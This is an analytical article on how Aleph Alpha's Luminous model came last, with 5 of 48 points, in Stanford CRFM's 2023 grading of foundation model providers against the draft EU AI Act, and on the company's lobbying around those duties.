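# Aleph Alpha's Luminous in Stanford's 2023 study of compliance with the draft EU AI Act

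## How the Stanford study turned a draft law into a score out of 48

In June 2023 researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) graded ten AI developers against twelve duties in a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Luminous, the language model of the German company Aleph Alpha, came last with 5 points out of 48. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* that the ten developers largely did not comply. According to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023), BLOOM, the model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest with 36 points, and Anthropic got 7.

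### The company and the draft law

Jonas Andrulis, a former research manager at Apple, and Samuel Weinbach, an AI specialist from Deloitte, founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in January 2019. According to the timeline on its website, the company released Luminous in April 2022. The model handled text and images in five languages, and the company sold it to firms and public bodies, not to the general public. Heidelberg, for example, used it from October 2022 in Lumi, a chatbot that answers residents' questions. In its press release *Luminous* (2023), the company said the model had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performed on a par with rivals that had around 175 billion.

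*This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) described how Aleph Alpha pitched itself on "European values" such as transparency and regulatory compliance. That makes its last place in a test of transparency and compliance more awkward than it would be for most startups. In 2024 the company stopped trying to outperform the leading models and turned to software that helps clients use anyone's model. Dingemanse (2025) noted that by February 2025 its website listed the details of Luminous as "deprecated". *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reported that Aleph Alpha agreed in September 2026 to merge with the Canadian developer Cohere, and that the combined company will keep Cohere's name.

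The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle a position on such a proposal, then negotiate the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Stanford study appeared the next day. Parliament's draft was then the only version with separate duties for providers of foundation models, co-author Daniel Zhang said in Tech Brew's *Stanford* (2023). The Act uses "provider" to mean the company or group that develops a model and makes it available.

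Most of those duties sit in Article 28b, which Parliament added to the Commission's proposal. In the official text from the European Parliament (2024), the article obliges every provider of a foundation model to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks
- use only datasets under appropriate governance
- reach appropriate levels of performance, safety and cybersecurity
- limit energy use
- write documentation for downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on the model
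- run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

Providers of generative models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Annex VIII of the draft lists what a provider must enter in the EU database. The article made no exception for open-source models. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, a later CRFM analysis by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024), gives the penalties under Parliament's draft as 2 percent of worldwide turnover or €10 million.

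### From 22 duties to 48 points

The researchers searched the draft for "foundation model" and related terms, then read all 349 pages to catch anything the search had missed. They found 22 duties and kept the 12 they thought an outsider could meaningfully assess from public information.

Five of the ten excluded duties made little sense before the Act was in place: registration in a database that did not yet exist, compliance before market launch, quality management, safeguards against illegal content, and "appropriate levels" of performance and safety. The researchers treated two others, giving the provider's name and the model's name, as trivial. They judged it too early to assess the duty to keep technical documentation for ten years, since foundation models had not existed that long. A duty to follow general principles such as human oversight added nothing to the more specific duties.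 They merged the duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system with the similar duty about machine-generated content.

The Stanford researchers wrote a rubric for each duty they kept, with scores from 0 to 4 points. With twelve duties, the maximum total is 48. The table lists the four groups of duties, where each duty comes from, and what a provider had to publish to earn points.

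| Group | Duty | Place in Parliament's draft | What earned points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Data sources | Annex VIII | Naming the sources, their sizes and the stages of training |
| Data | Data governance | Article 28b(2)(b) | Describing how the provider vets its data |
| Data | Copyrighted data | Article 28b(4)(c) | Describing the copyrighted material and separating it from the rest |
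| Compute | Compute | Annex VIII | Model size, training time and hardware, number of operations, context |
| Compute | Energy | Article 28b(2)(d) | Energy use, emissions, method of measurement, steps to reduce them |
| Model | Capabilities and limitations | Annex VIII | A specific description with test results or examples |
| Model | Risks and mitigations | Annex VIII, Article 28b(2)(a) | Risks, countermeasures, evidence that these work, reasons for any gaps |
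| Model | Evaluations | Annex VIII, Article 28b(2)(c) | Measurements of accuracy, unintentional harm, malicious use and other factors |
| Model | Testing | Annex VIII, Article 28b(2)(c) | Internal test results, outside evaluations, outside attempts to break the model |
| Deployment | Machine-generated content | Article 28b(4)(a) | Telling users that a machine produced the content, and a way to identify it elsewhere |
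| Deployment | Member states | Annex VIII | Naming the EU countries where the model is or is not available |
| Deployment | Downstream documentation | Article 28b(2)(e) | Documentation, and a clear way of getting it to downstream providers |

*Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance*, in the repository that CRFM published with the study, contains the full scales. They come in two kinds. On the additive scales, a provider gets one point for each item it publishes, regardless of the others. The scale for compute, the computing work that goes into training a model, is additive. Providers got one point for stating the model's size, one for the training time together with the number and type of chips, one for the total in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and one for broader context, such as whose computers they used. A company that published only the size of its model therefore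 got 1 out of 4.

Other scales award points according to the quality of a provider's description. For copyrighted data, a provider earned 0 points for saying nothing, 1 for a vague acknowledgement such as a mention of "Internet data", 2 or 3 for some grounded discussion of specific copyrighted works, and 4 only for a fine-grained separation of copyrighted from other material. These scales require more judgment from the grader. Two people can easily check whether a company has published a FLOP count, but they may well disagree about whether a paragraph on copyright is "vague" or "grounded", and the rubric gives no rule for choosing between 2 and 3.

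The researchers then picked ten major providers and one flagship model for each, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, Meta's LLaMA and Luminous. They used only public information. The two lead authors independently graded every provider on every duty, giving 120 grades each, and the whole team settled the final scores in a panel discussion. According to the repository's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act*, each grade comes with a justification and a source.

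Before the panel met, the two graders had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for luck. If p_o is the share of grades on which two people agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each grade, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 30 percent of the grades, for example, a kappa of 0.74 would correspond to agreement on about 82 percent, or roughly 98 of the 120. That is good for a task that requires this much judgement, and it makes it unlikely that Luminous came last because of one grader's personal judgement. It doesn't show that the rubric measures the right things, since both graders used the same one.

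### Publication and compliance

The study measured how much providers had published, although its title is about whether they comply. How close publishing comes to compliance depends on the duty.

For most of the twelve requirements, the scoring fits the draft tolerably well. Seven rest on Annex VIII, which lists what a provider would have to enter in a public EU database, so published information is roughly what the draft required. The copyright duty also required providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary". The researchers still had to decide how much detail is sufficient, and a fine-grained separation of copyrighted from other material is arguably more than a summary.

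The rubric fits the draft law worst on energy. Article 28b required providers to design their models using applicable standards to reduce energy use and waste, but postponed this duty until European standards were published, which had not happened by June 2023. The same paragraph required that models be able to measure and log their energy consumption. The postponement comes before this requirement and may not apply to it. The paragraph did not require providers to publish any figures, but the rubric awards all four energy points for disclosing energy use, emissions, how the provider measured them, and what it did to reduce them. A provider that built an efficient model and logged its energy use but published nothing would therefore score 0, despite having a good claim to have met the duty. It could score 3 without saving any energy by publishing its energy use, its emissions and how it measured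 them.

Data governance has a similar problem. The draft required providers to use only datasets that had gone through appropriate checks, in particular for suitability and bias. This requirement covered how providers worked, but the rubric scored what they disclosed. A provider got 0 points if it did not discuss governance, 1 for a vague mention, and 2 or 3 for describing specific protocols. A provider that checked its data carefully but published nothing about it therefore scored the same as one that did no checks.

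Documentation for downstream providers is a milder case, though it matters for a company with Aleph Alpha's customers. The draft required documentation that would let those customers meet their own obligations, and a provider can supply that privately with a contract. The graders could give credit only for documents, or a way of supplying them, that were visible from outside. Luminous scored zero on energy, data governance and downstream documentation, as Techzine's *Research* reported. Those zeros account for 12 of the 43 points it missed. Each zero means the graders found nothing public that met even the lowest step of the scale, so it is weak evidence about what the company did in-house.

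The 2023 scale does not separate disclosure requirements, under which a provider must give information to somebody, from substantive requirements, under which it must adopt some practice. Bommasani and colleagues at CRFM drew that distinction in their 2024 analysis of Parliament's draft and the final Act, and also recorded who receives the information. Among the final Act's disclosure duties specific to general-purpose AI models, its term for foundation models, only the summary of training data must be made public. Most of the other information goes to authorities or downstream providers. A low score for public disclosure in 2023 is therefore an even less reliable guide to compliance with the final Act than with the draft.

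Adding up the rows is also a problem because every duty counts for 4 points, so naming the EU countries where a model is on sale weighs as much as identifying and reducing its risks. Nothing in the draft supports that weighting or the idea of partial compliance. The authors nevertheless sometimes treat points as a measure of compliance. To show that high scores were feasible, they took the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's grades on each duty, which gives 42 points, and called this "almost 90% compliance". The exercise shows that one company or the other was already publishing most of what the rubric required, but not whether a regulator would have accepted it.

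Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They wrote that their reading of the draft "is not genuine statutory interpretation", that the trilogue could still change the text, and that providers should respond to the scores with corrections. Zhang told Tech Brew that the draft had no specifics on enforcement or evaluation metrics, so the researchers had to write their own. Stanford CRFM added on the repository's front page that none of the analysis is legally binding. These caveats fairly answer anyone who reads 5 out of 48 as a legal finding. They do less to address the problems in the energy and data governance rows, which come more from grading what providers published when the draft required a practice than from vague wording.

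The researchers also argued that their scores, if anything, make providers look more compliant than they are. The 12 duties leave out some of the most substantive of the 22, such as appropriate levels of safety and safeguards against illegal content, and so understate how hard full compliance would be. Providers with low scores, they wrote, "will have even more work to do". The full list is indeed longer, but public information could not show how much of that work a company that disclosed little had already done.

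## Where Luminous gained and lost its points

Luminous scored 1 on five of the twelve duties and 0 on the other seven. Techzine listed these scores in words, and they match the study's figure. *Counter Turing Test (CT2)* (2023), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reprints that figure in full. The table compares Luminous's scores with the average of the other nine models, calculated from the figure, and lists the easiest ways Luminous could have scored higher.

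| Duty | Luminous | Average of the other nine | What would have raised the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources | 0 | 2.4 | Any description, even one as vague as "Internet data" |
| Data governance | 0 | 2.1 | A vague mention of how the company vets its data |
| Copyrighted data | 0 | 0.8 | A vague acknowledgement of copyright |
| Compute | 1 | 1.8 | Training time and chips, total operations, or context such as whose computers |
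| Energy | 0 | 1.8 | Energy use, emissions, method of measurement, or steps to reduce them |
| Capabilities and limitations | 1 | 2.9 | Some discussion of specific capabilities and limitations |
| Risks and mitigations | 0 | 1.8 | A list of risks, or a list of countermeasures |
| Evaluations | 1 | 1.6 | Measurements of bias, of malicious use, or of a quality such as robustness |
| Testing | 0 | 1.1 | Internal test results, an outside evaluation, or an outside attempt to break the model |
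| Machine-generated content | 1 | 2.2 | Fuller notice to users that a machine wrote the text, or a watermark |
| Member states | 1 | 0.9 | A list of the EU countries where the company allows or bars use |
| Downstream documentation | 0 | 2.7 | A general acknowledgement that customers need information |
| Total | 5 | 22.0 | |

Aleph Alpha could have turned five of Luminous's seven zeros into 1s by publishing a sentence or a short list for each. This would have doubled the total without changing how the company built or sold the model.

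The reasons suggested below are inferences from the rubric and from what Aleph Alpha had published by June 2023, not the graders' written justifications.

### Data, compute and energy

Luminous scored 1 point out of 20 on the three data requirements, compute and energy combined. BLOOM scored 19, as did GPT-NeoX from EleutherAI, a research group that releases its models openly.

The one point was for compute. Aleph Alpha's *Performance Report Luminous*, released in February 2023, stated the model's size, which is enough for one point. The report did not give the training time, the hardware or the number of operations. It did give the amount of training text: about 588 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest model. A common rule of thumb takes six operations per parameter per token, so a reader could have estimated the total:

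6 × 70 billion × 588 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs.

Under the rubric, however, providers get the point only for stating the figure, not for making it possible to guess. Aleph Alpha published further figures in 2024, too late for the study.

Luminous scored 1 for compute, while BLOOM, GPT-NeoX, LLaMA and Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion v2, got full marks. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude all scored 0. Compute is the only duty on which Luminous beat either GPT-4 or PaLM 2. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give the model's size, hardware or training compute, citing competition and safety.

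The zero for data sources is harder to explain. Aleph Alpha had described a "curated multilingual corpus" with sources in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Readers could not learn from this which websites or books the company used, or how it checked them for bias. But the rubric gives "Internet data" as an example of a description worth one point, and that is uninformative too. The word "curated" might even count as a vague mention of data governance. At most two points are at stake. Perhaps the graders worked from the press release, which gives the model's size but does not describe the corpus, or perhaps they read the report and found the phrase too thin.

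Luminous scored 0 on copyright, but so did seven of the other nine models, so the score is weak evidence about Aleph Alpha in particular. Only BLOOM, with 3, and GPT-NeoX, with 4, scored above 0.

Half the models, including Luminous, scored 0 on energy. In the February press release, Aleph Alpha had called Luminous "twice as efficient" as its rivals, with lower resource consumption in use, because it had fewer parameters. The claim is plausible, since a smaller model usually needs less energy per answer. But the company gave no measurement of energy or emissions, and the comparison did not cover energy used in training. Parliament's draft did not require published figures, so this is probably the score that Aleph Alpha could best argue understated its compliance.

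### The model itself

Luminous got 2 of the 16 points for the four duties about the model. One was for evaluations, and the performance report fits that score well. Aleph Alpha tested its largest model on 16 tasks, including question answering, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, using EleutherAI's testing package. On multiple-choice questions, the package checks whether the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. The company compared the results with those of BLOOM, Meta's OPT and a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, then added 12 more tasks and two smaller versions of Luminous.

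All of this measures accuracy, which is worth one point. A robustness test could have earned another, but the closest thing in the report was a comparison of two ways to separate the examples in a prompt. Average accuracy barely differed, at 55.3 percent with one separator and 55.7 percent with the other. GPT-NeoX also got 1 for evaluations, so an open release did not guarantee a good score.

Luminous earned its other point for capabilities and limitations, where the graders evidently found only a generic description. The performance report covered what the models could do, but the duty also covers what they can't do. The other nine models averaged 2.9 on this duty, their highest average on any of the twelve.

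Luminous's zero for testing is less obvious. The rubric gives 1 or 2 points for publishing the process and results of significant internal tests, and Aleph Alpha's benchmark report could fit that description. But the graders do not seem to have counted a company's own benchmark runs as testing, since LLaMA scored 2 for evaluations and 0 for testing. If they did the same throughout, Luminous's zero is consistent with the other grades.

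The most damaging of Luminous's seven zeros is for risks and mitigations. It was the only one of the ten models to score zero on this requirement, where just listing risks earns a point. Even Claude, with 7 points overall, got 1. Aleph Alpha had described a safeguard in Lumi, Heidelberg's chatbot. According to the company, Lumi answers only from data the city provides and gives a source for every statement. That is a real safeguard against invented answers, but it is part of one product built on Luminous and would not protect other customers.

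Like the other zeros, this one reflects only what was public, so it does not show that Aleph Alpha had ignored the risks or that Luminous was unsafe. Co-author Kevin Klyman told Axios that providers often don't disclose how well their countermeasures work, so "we cannot tell just how risky some foundation models are". No provider in the study explained why its remaining risks could not be reduced, so none got the fourth point.

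Finding out whether Luminous was safe would have required testing both the model and the products built on it. Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, argue that each application needs its own tests because the requirements depend on the use. An automated lending system, for example, has to meet higher standards of fairness than quality control in a factory. Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed replacing the Stanford study's manual grades for risk with an index of how often a model makes things up. That index at least measures behaviour, though it covers only one kind of risk. They calculated it for 15 models, but not for Luminous.

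### Deployment

Luminous got 2 of the 12 points for deployment, against 11 for PaLM 2. It scored 1 for machine-generated content, where GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude, Cohere's Command and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 all scored 3. The rubric gives 1 to 3 points for telling users that a machine produced the text, but does not define the difference between 1 and 3. Even if Aleph Alpha left such notices to the firms and public bodies that built services on Luminous, that would do little to explain its lower score, because Cohere and AI21 Labs also sold their models to developers and scored 3.

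Luminous's score of 1 for member states is also odd, because *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* defines only three scores for this duty: 0 for no description of deployment in the EU, 2 for naming the countries where the provider permits or prohibits use, and 4 for a detailed account of its practice in each country. Greenberg reported the same score in *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?*, so it is not a copying error in the reprinted figure. The panel presumably gave partial credit for something less than a list of countries. Under a strict reading of the rubric, Luminous would have got 0 or 2, for a total of 4 or 6, and would have come last either way.

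Six of the other models scored 0 on this duty, so Luminous beat the average. It still missed a point that should have been easy to earn for a German company whose customers included the city of Heidelberg.

Luminous fell furthest below average on downstream documentation, scoring 0 against an average of 2.7. The rubric gives 2 points if relevant documentation exists, even if it's unclear how customers receive it. Aleph Alpha had a public documentation site for developers, linked from the performance report. The graders may have missed it, or decided that instructions for using a model don't give customers what they need to meet their own obligations under the Act. The second seems more likely to me, because Claude and Jurassic-2 also got 0.

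Bommasani and colleagues called better documentation for developers "low-hanging fruit". Such documentation also mattered commercially because, as Techzine pointed out, Aleph Alpha already had a contract for Luminous with the IT company HPE, which was offering language models to its own customers.

### Open and closed models

The study found a clear divide between openly released models and restricted or closed ones. It counted BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA as broadly open, and PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude as restricted or closed. Of the other four, Stable Diffusion v2 belongs with the open models because anyone could download it. Command, Jurassic-2 and Luminous belong with the closed ones because their makers sold access through an API, which lets customers' software use a model without having a copy. The table adds up the figure's scores by group.

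| Model | Release | Data, compute and energy (of 20) | Model (of 16) | Deployment (of 12) | Total (of 48) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLOOM | Open | 19 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-NeoX | Open | 19 | 5 | 5 | 29 |
| PaLM 2 | Closed | 5 | 11 | 11 | 27 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 3 | 14 | 8 | 25 |
| Command | Closed | 7 | 9 | 7 | 23 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | Open | 13 | 5 | 4 | 22 |
| LLaMA | Open | 14 | 5 | 2 | 21 |
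| Jurassic-2 | Closed | 0 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude | Closed | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Luminous | Closed | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Bommasani and colleagues offered two explanations. Groups that release models openly tend to value transparency, while companies that sell access may see their data as a competitive advantage or, where it includes copyrighted works, a liability. But a company that offers its model through an API can monitor and influence how people use it, which is much harder once anyone can download a copy.

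Every open model outscored every closed one on data, compute and energy, where the lowest open score was 13 and the highest closed score was 7. The closed models' lead on deployment was weaker than "clear divide" suggests, since BLOOM scored 7 points, the same as Command and more than Claude. The closed models did better on machine-generated content and member states, but BLOOM and Stable Diffusion v2 got full marks for downstream documentation.

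Like most closed models, Luminous scored poorly on data and compute, but it lacked the deployment points that usually make up for some of that. Its 2 points for deployment were the lowest of any closed model. This put it below Claude, even though Claude scored the same on the model duties and one point less on compute. The other five closed models averaged 8.2 points on the model duties and 6.8 on deployment, so Luminous trailed them by more on the model duties (6.2 points) than on deployment (4.8).

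Luminous's place in the bottom group is more certain than its exact rank. Two more points would have tied it with Claude, and graders might have given it one or both for the vague description of its corpus. A generous regrade of all the doubtful rows (data sources, data governance, testing, member states and downstream documentation) would add about 7 points, bringing its total to 12. Luminous would then pass Claude and Jurassic-2 if their scores stayed the same, but it would still be far below LLaMA's 21.

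The researchers advised providers to copy the best providers with a similar release strategy. The highest scores by closed models on each duty add up to 33 points, including Luminous's own point for compute. Other closed models had therefore already earned 28 of the 43 points that Luminous missed. Ten of the remaining 15 were for copyright, compute and energy, where closed models disclosed almost nothing.

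## Press coverage and Aleph Alpha's lobbying on the same duties

Most coverage focused on the overall result, but Axios and Techzine singled out Aleph Alpha. Axios put the company "at the bottom of the pile" in a story on 22 June 2023. Techzine mentioned Luminous's last place alongside the company's deal with HPE. It also presented the study as an answer to businesses that called the AI Act unworkable, because the researchers had concluded that providers could feasibly comply. The Decoder's *No foundational LLM currently complies with EU AI Act* reported that none of the ten models complied fully, and its text named only the two highest scorers, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX.

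A limited search found no German-language report of the score and no reply from Aleph Alpha, although the researchers had invited providers to respond. The company's views on the duties are much easier to find because it was lobbying on them at the time.

### Andrulis's objections in May 2023

On 24 May 2023, three weeks before the study appeared, the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI. In his written statement for the hearing, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, Andrulis objected to much of Article 28b as it then stood.

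His main complaint was cost. Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million, which he put at three orders of magnitude less than OpenAI. He wrote that start-ups, unlike large foreign companies, lacked the large legal teams needed to meet demands for documentation, transparency and risk assessment. The draft's vague terms made this worse, since customers were already raising possible future requirements in contract negotiations.

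Andrulis asked how a small company could analyse foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, when it would have to employ or buy in experts on all of them. He had similar concerns about technical documentation and instructions for use, the copyright summary, and the evaluation and testing needed to show appropriate levels of performance and safety. He added that providers should not face excessive demands to document and justify their choice of training data. He also wanted lawmakers to deal with data protection, copyright and climate protection in other laws.

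The table sets these objections beside Luminous's scores. The comparison is an inference from the two texts. Neither Andrulis nor the Stanford researchers made it, and some of the matches are loose.

| Andrulis's objection | Closest duties in the study | Luminous's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excessive documentation of how providers choose and curate training data | Data sources, data governance | 0, 0 |
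| A public summary of copyrighted training data, and copyright rules in the Act generally | Copyrighted data | 0 |
| Climate rules in the Act | Energy | 0 |
| Risk analysis, for example with independent experts | Risks and mitigations | 0 |
| Evaluation with independent experts, and extensive testing | Evaluations, testing | 1, 0 |
| Extensive technical documentation and instructions for use | Downstream documentation | 0 |

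Luminous scored zero on seven duties, and Andrulis had objected to all of them. It scored 1 on the other five, of which he had objected only to evaluations. The other nine models did nearly as well on the eight duties in the table as on the remaining four, averaging 1.8 points against 1.9.

The pattern is striking, but it depends on one-point differences and on how one does the matching. "Extensive technical documentation" could also cover compute and capabilities, for example, which would make the pattern less clear. The draft also required much more than the rubric covered, including the full risk analysis that Andrulis objected to.

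Andrulis did support some transparency, but towards customers rather than the public. He wrote that companies using generative AI, especially in high-risk areas, need to know about the provider's methods and to understand and control the environment in which the model runs.

### Lobbying during the trilogue

According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing. In August, Andrulis met the whole government at its retreat in Meseberg. The German watchdog LobbyControl obtained some of the company's lobbying papers, in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI models rather than the models themselves.

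The company entered Germany's official lobby register on 17 August 2023 and listed the AI Act among its subjects. That first entry, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), lists 51 to 60 people working on lobbying but names only five. The larger number is probably a mistake, since a later entry, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), reports a total of 0.35 full-time posts and between €30,001 and €40,000 in spending for 2023. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so these figures may leave out work in Brussels. Even so, the budget was very small for a company with that much access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* put the tech industry's EU lobbying budgets at €113 million.

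The company's most detailed public position was more accommodating than its lobbying papers suggest. On 24 October it joined two other AI companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, in the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). This was a response to a plan from Spain, which then chaired the Council, to put heavier duties on the most capable models. The signatories accepted that providers of all foundation models should document:

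- the training and fine-tuning data, and how they collected it
- the model's risks and the results of any evaluations
- its environmental impact
- the training process, including code and configuration settings

They also accepted internal red-teaming, in which a provider's own staff try to make a model misbehave. Together these commitments relate to seven of the eight duties in the table above, including energy, which Andrulis had wanted left out of the Act five months earlier. The signatories did not offer the eighth, a summary of copyrighted training data.

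The statement repeatedly made disclosure subject to intellectual property and business secrets, and it left publication largely optional. Under the proposal, providers that published their model, its risk documentation and a guide for downstream providers would have no further obligations. Providers of closed models could keep most of this from the public, but would have to share information with downstream providers, let outsiders red-team the model before release, and have independent auditors check it regularly afterwards. Aleph Alpha could have met all these requirements with Luminous and still scored badly on Stanford's rubric.

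Still, Luminous was a closed model, so Aleph Alpha had signed a plan that would place fairly heavy duties on models like its own. The four signatories presented the plan as a "possible middle ground", and it may not have been Aleph Alpha's first choice.

The trilogue broke down around 10 November. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that France and Germany led the opposition to rules for foundation models and argued that domestic companies such as the French start-up Mistral would suffer. On 18 November the two governments and Italy circulated a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted a code of conduct instead of rules in the Act, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. Providers would publish technical data sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies. The governments wrote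 that the risks lay in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", much as Aleph Alpha had argued in its lobbying papers. But they asked considerably less of providers than Aleph Alpha had in the statement it signed in October.

Several observers blamed the companies for the governments' position. Bareis (2023) wrote in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that the three countries acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral, and Tech Policy Press gave a similar account. Fortune (2023) wrote that the German government's enthusiasm for Aleph Alpha was a likely motive. Corporate Europe Observatory made the strongest claim, that lobbying by the two start-ups "tipped the scales".

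The evidence shows that Aleph Alpha had access to the German government and that the two came to hold similar views, but not that the meetings changed the government's mind. Many others were asking for the same things. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported, the day before the joint paper, that the German and French industry federations had written to the negotiators to oppose two-tier rules. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft had told the Commission in March to regulate the risk of applications and not the technology. Meta objected that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", which is almost exactly what Andrulis had told the Bundestag.

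The Stanford study had little visible part in any of this. Corporate Europe Observatory cited only its general findings in *Byte by byte*. Neither that group nor Bareis suggested that Luminous's score affected the negotiations.

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December. Four days later, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed it. The company expected that late changes would prevent overregulation in some areas, but warned that undefined legal terms could still hurt smaller providers. It also promised to implement the rules "in an exemplary manner". Andrulis later called the Act "not horrible" and previous drafts "much worse", according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act is 'not horrible,' Aleph Alpha CEO says*.

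### Self-interest or the costs of a small firm

In May 2023 Aleph Alpha was opposing duties that it mostly did not meet, at least by the Stanford researchers' measure. That does not fully explain why it opposed them. By October it had issued a statement accepting some form of most of these duties. In the same statement it opposed using training compute to decide which models should face stricter rules, even though a compute threshold would probably have favoured a company with a fairly small model.

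A company's failure to meet a duty also doesn't reliably predict whether it lobbied against that duty. The two did coincide on copyright, where Google and Meta both opposed the disclosure duty and their models scored 0. But Meta also objected to reporting environmental impact, and LLaMA must have earned at least 2 of the 4 energy points to reach its total for data, compute and energy. Companies may oppose a legal duty to publish something they already publish voluntarily.

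Andrulis's own explanation was that regulation costs a small firm proportionally more. This is plausible in general, because a legal opinion on fundamental rights costs about the same whether the client has €28 million or €20 billion. Björn Ommer, who leads a computer vision group at LMU Munich, shared this concern at a press briefing in January 2024, published as Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). He warned that big firms could afford the rules while smaller ones might find them too risky.

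At the same briefing, the law professor Philipp Hacker agreed that compliance would be a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies, especially those building high-risk applications. But he said it was typically no problem for start-ups that develop advanced foundation models, because developing the models is so expensive anyway. This distinction counts against Aleph Alpha, which develops such models. The company's finances had also changed since May, and by January 2024 it had raised more than $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024), though Andrulis was still warning that the Act would divert founders' energy into compliance.

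Bareis also argued that exempting model providers to help small companies shifts the costs to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that build on the models. Aleph Alpha wanted customers of both kinds.

EleutherAI's score of 19 out of 20 for data, compute and energy is good evidence that disclosure need not be expensive. If a non-commercial research group could describe its training data and hardware in detail, Aleph Alpha could have afforded to as well. Andrulis had in effect answered this point in May, when he wrote that academic research needs transparency and reproducibility, while commercial developers often have to build proprietary technology that they can make money from. The distinction is fair and fits the study's divide between open and closed models. But it shifts the argument from expense to secrecy, and large companies also have reason to withhold their data sources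 to protect a competitive advantage.

EleutherAI is also a poor test of the duties that Andrulis described as most burdensome. Its model GPT-NeoX scored only 5 out of 16 on the model duties, so it doesn't show that a small organisation could easily do the risk analysis the draft requires. Cohere, another young company selling access to a closed model, is a better comparison. It scored 9 on those duties and Luminous scored 2, so a company could evidently protect its commercial secrets and still publish more than Aleph Alpha did.

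Cost is therefore a reasonable explanation for the objection to expert risk analysis, and secrecy for the objection to documenting training data, but neither explains why the company had not published even a short list of risks.

### Which duties survived in the final Act

Corporate Europe Observatory judged the three governments' campaign "largely successful", whereas Hacker told the January briefing that it had very likely failed. They were using different baselines. The governments had asked that foundation models face no binding rules, but the final Act includes such rules and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, raised the maximum fine to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. However, several of the duties in Parliament's draft became narrower.

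The table shows how the final Act treats the twelve tested duties. The Act applies the label "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models, which by default include those trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOPs.

| Tested duty | What the final Act requires | Who receives the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources | A summary of the training data, plus details of where it came from | The public gets the summary, authorities can request the details |
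| Data governance | A description of how the provider selected data and checked it for bias, but no rule limiting which datasets it may use | Authorities, on request |
| Copyrighted data | A policy for complying with copyright law; the training-data summary need not single out copyrighted works | The public gets the summary |
| Compute | The computing resources and time used in training | Authorities, on request |
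| Energy | Known or estimated energy consumption, but no duty to design for efficiency | Authorities, on request |
| Capabilities and limitations | Enough information for customers to understand them | Downstream providers |
| Risks and mitigations, evaluations, testing | Risk assessment and mitigation, model evaluation and adversarial testing, only for models with systemic risk | Authorities |
| Machine-generated content | Notice to people dealing with an AI system, and machine-readable marking of its output | Users |
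| Member states | No equivalent duty for models | Nobody |
| Downstream documentation | Documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems | Downstream providers |

Eight of the twelve duties therefore still apply in some form to a company like Aleph Alpha. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from many of them unless the model poses systemic risk.

The Act's requirements on copyright and sustainability, two subjects Andrulis had wanted out of it, shrank considerably. Hacker welcomed the change on copyright, since a provider with billions of data points no longer has to check each one for protected material. Hacker regretted that almost everything on sustainability had gone except the duty to report energy use, and suspected that negotiators had dropped the rest to get a deal. In July 2026, Aleph Alpha registered new lobbying for a "technology-open" interpretation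 of copyright rules, according to the Lobbyregister's *Technologieoffene Auslegung und Umsetzung des Urheberrechts* (2026).

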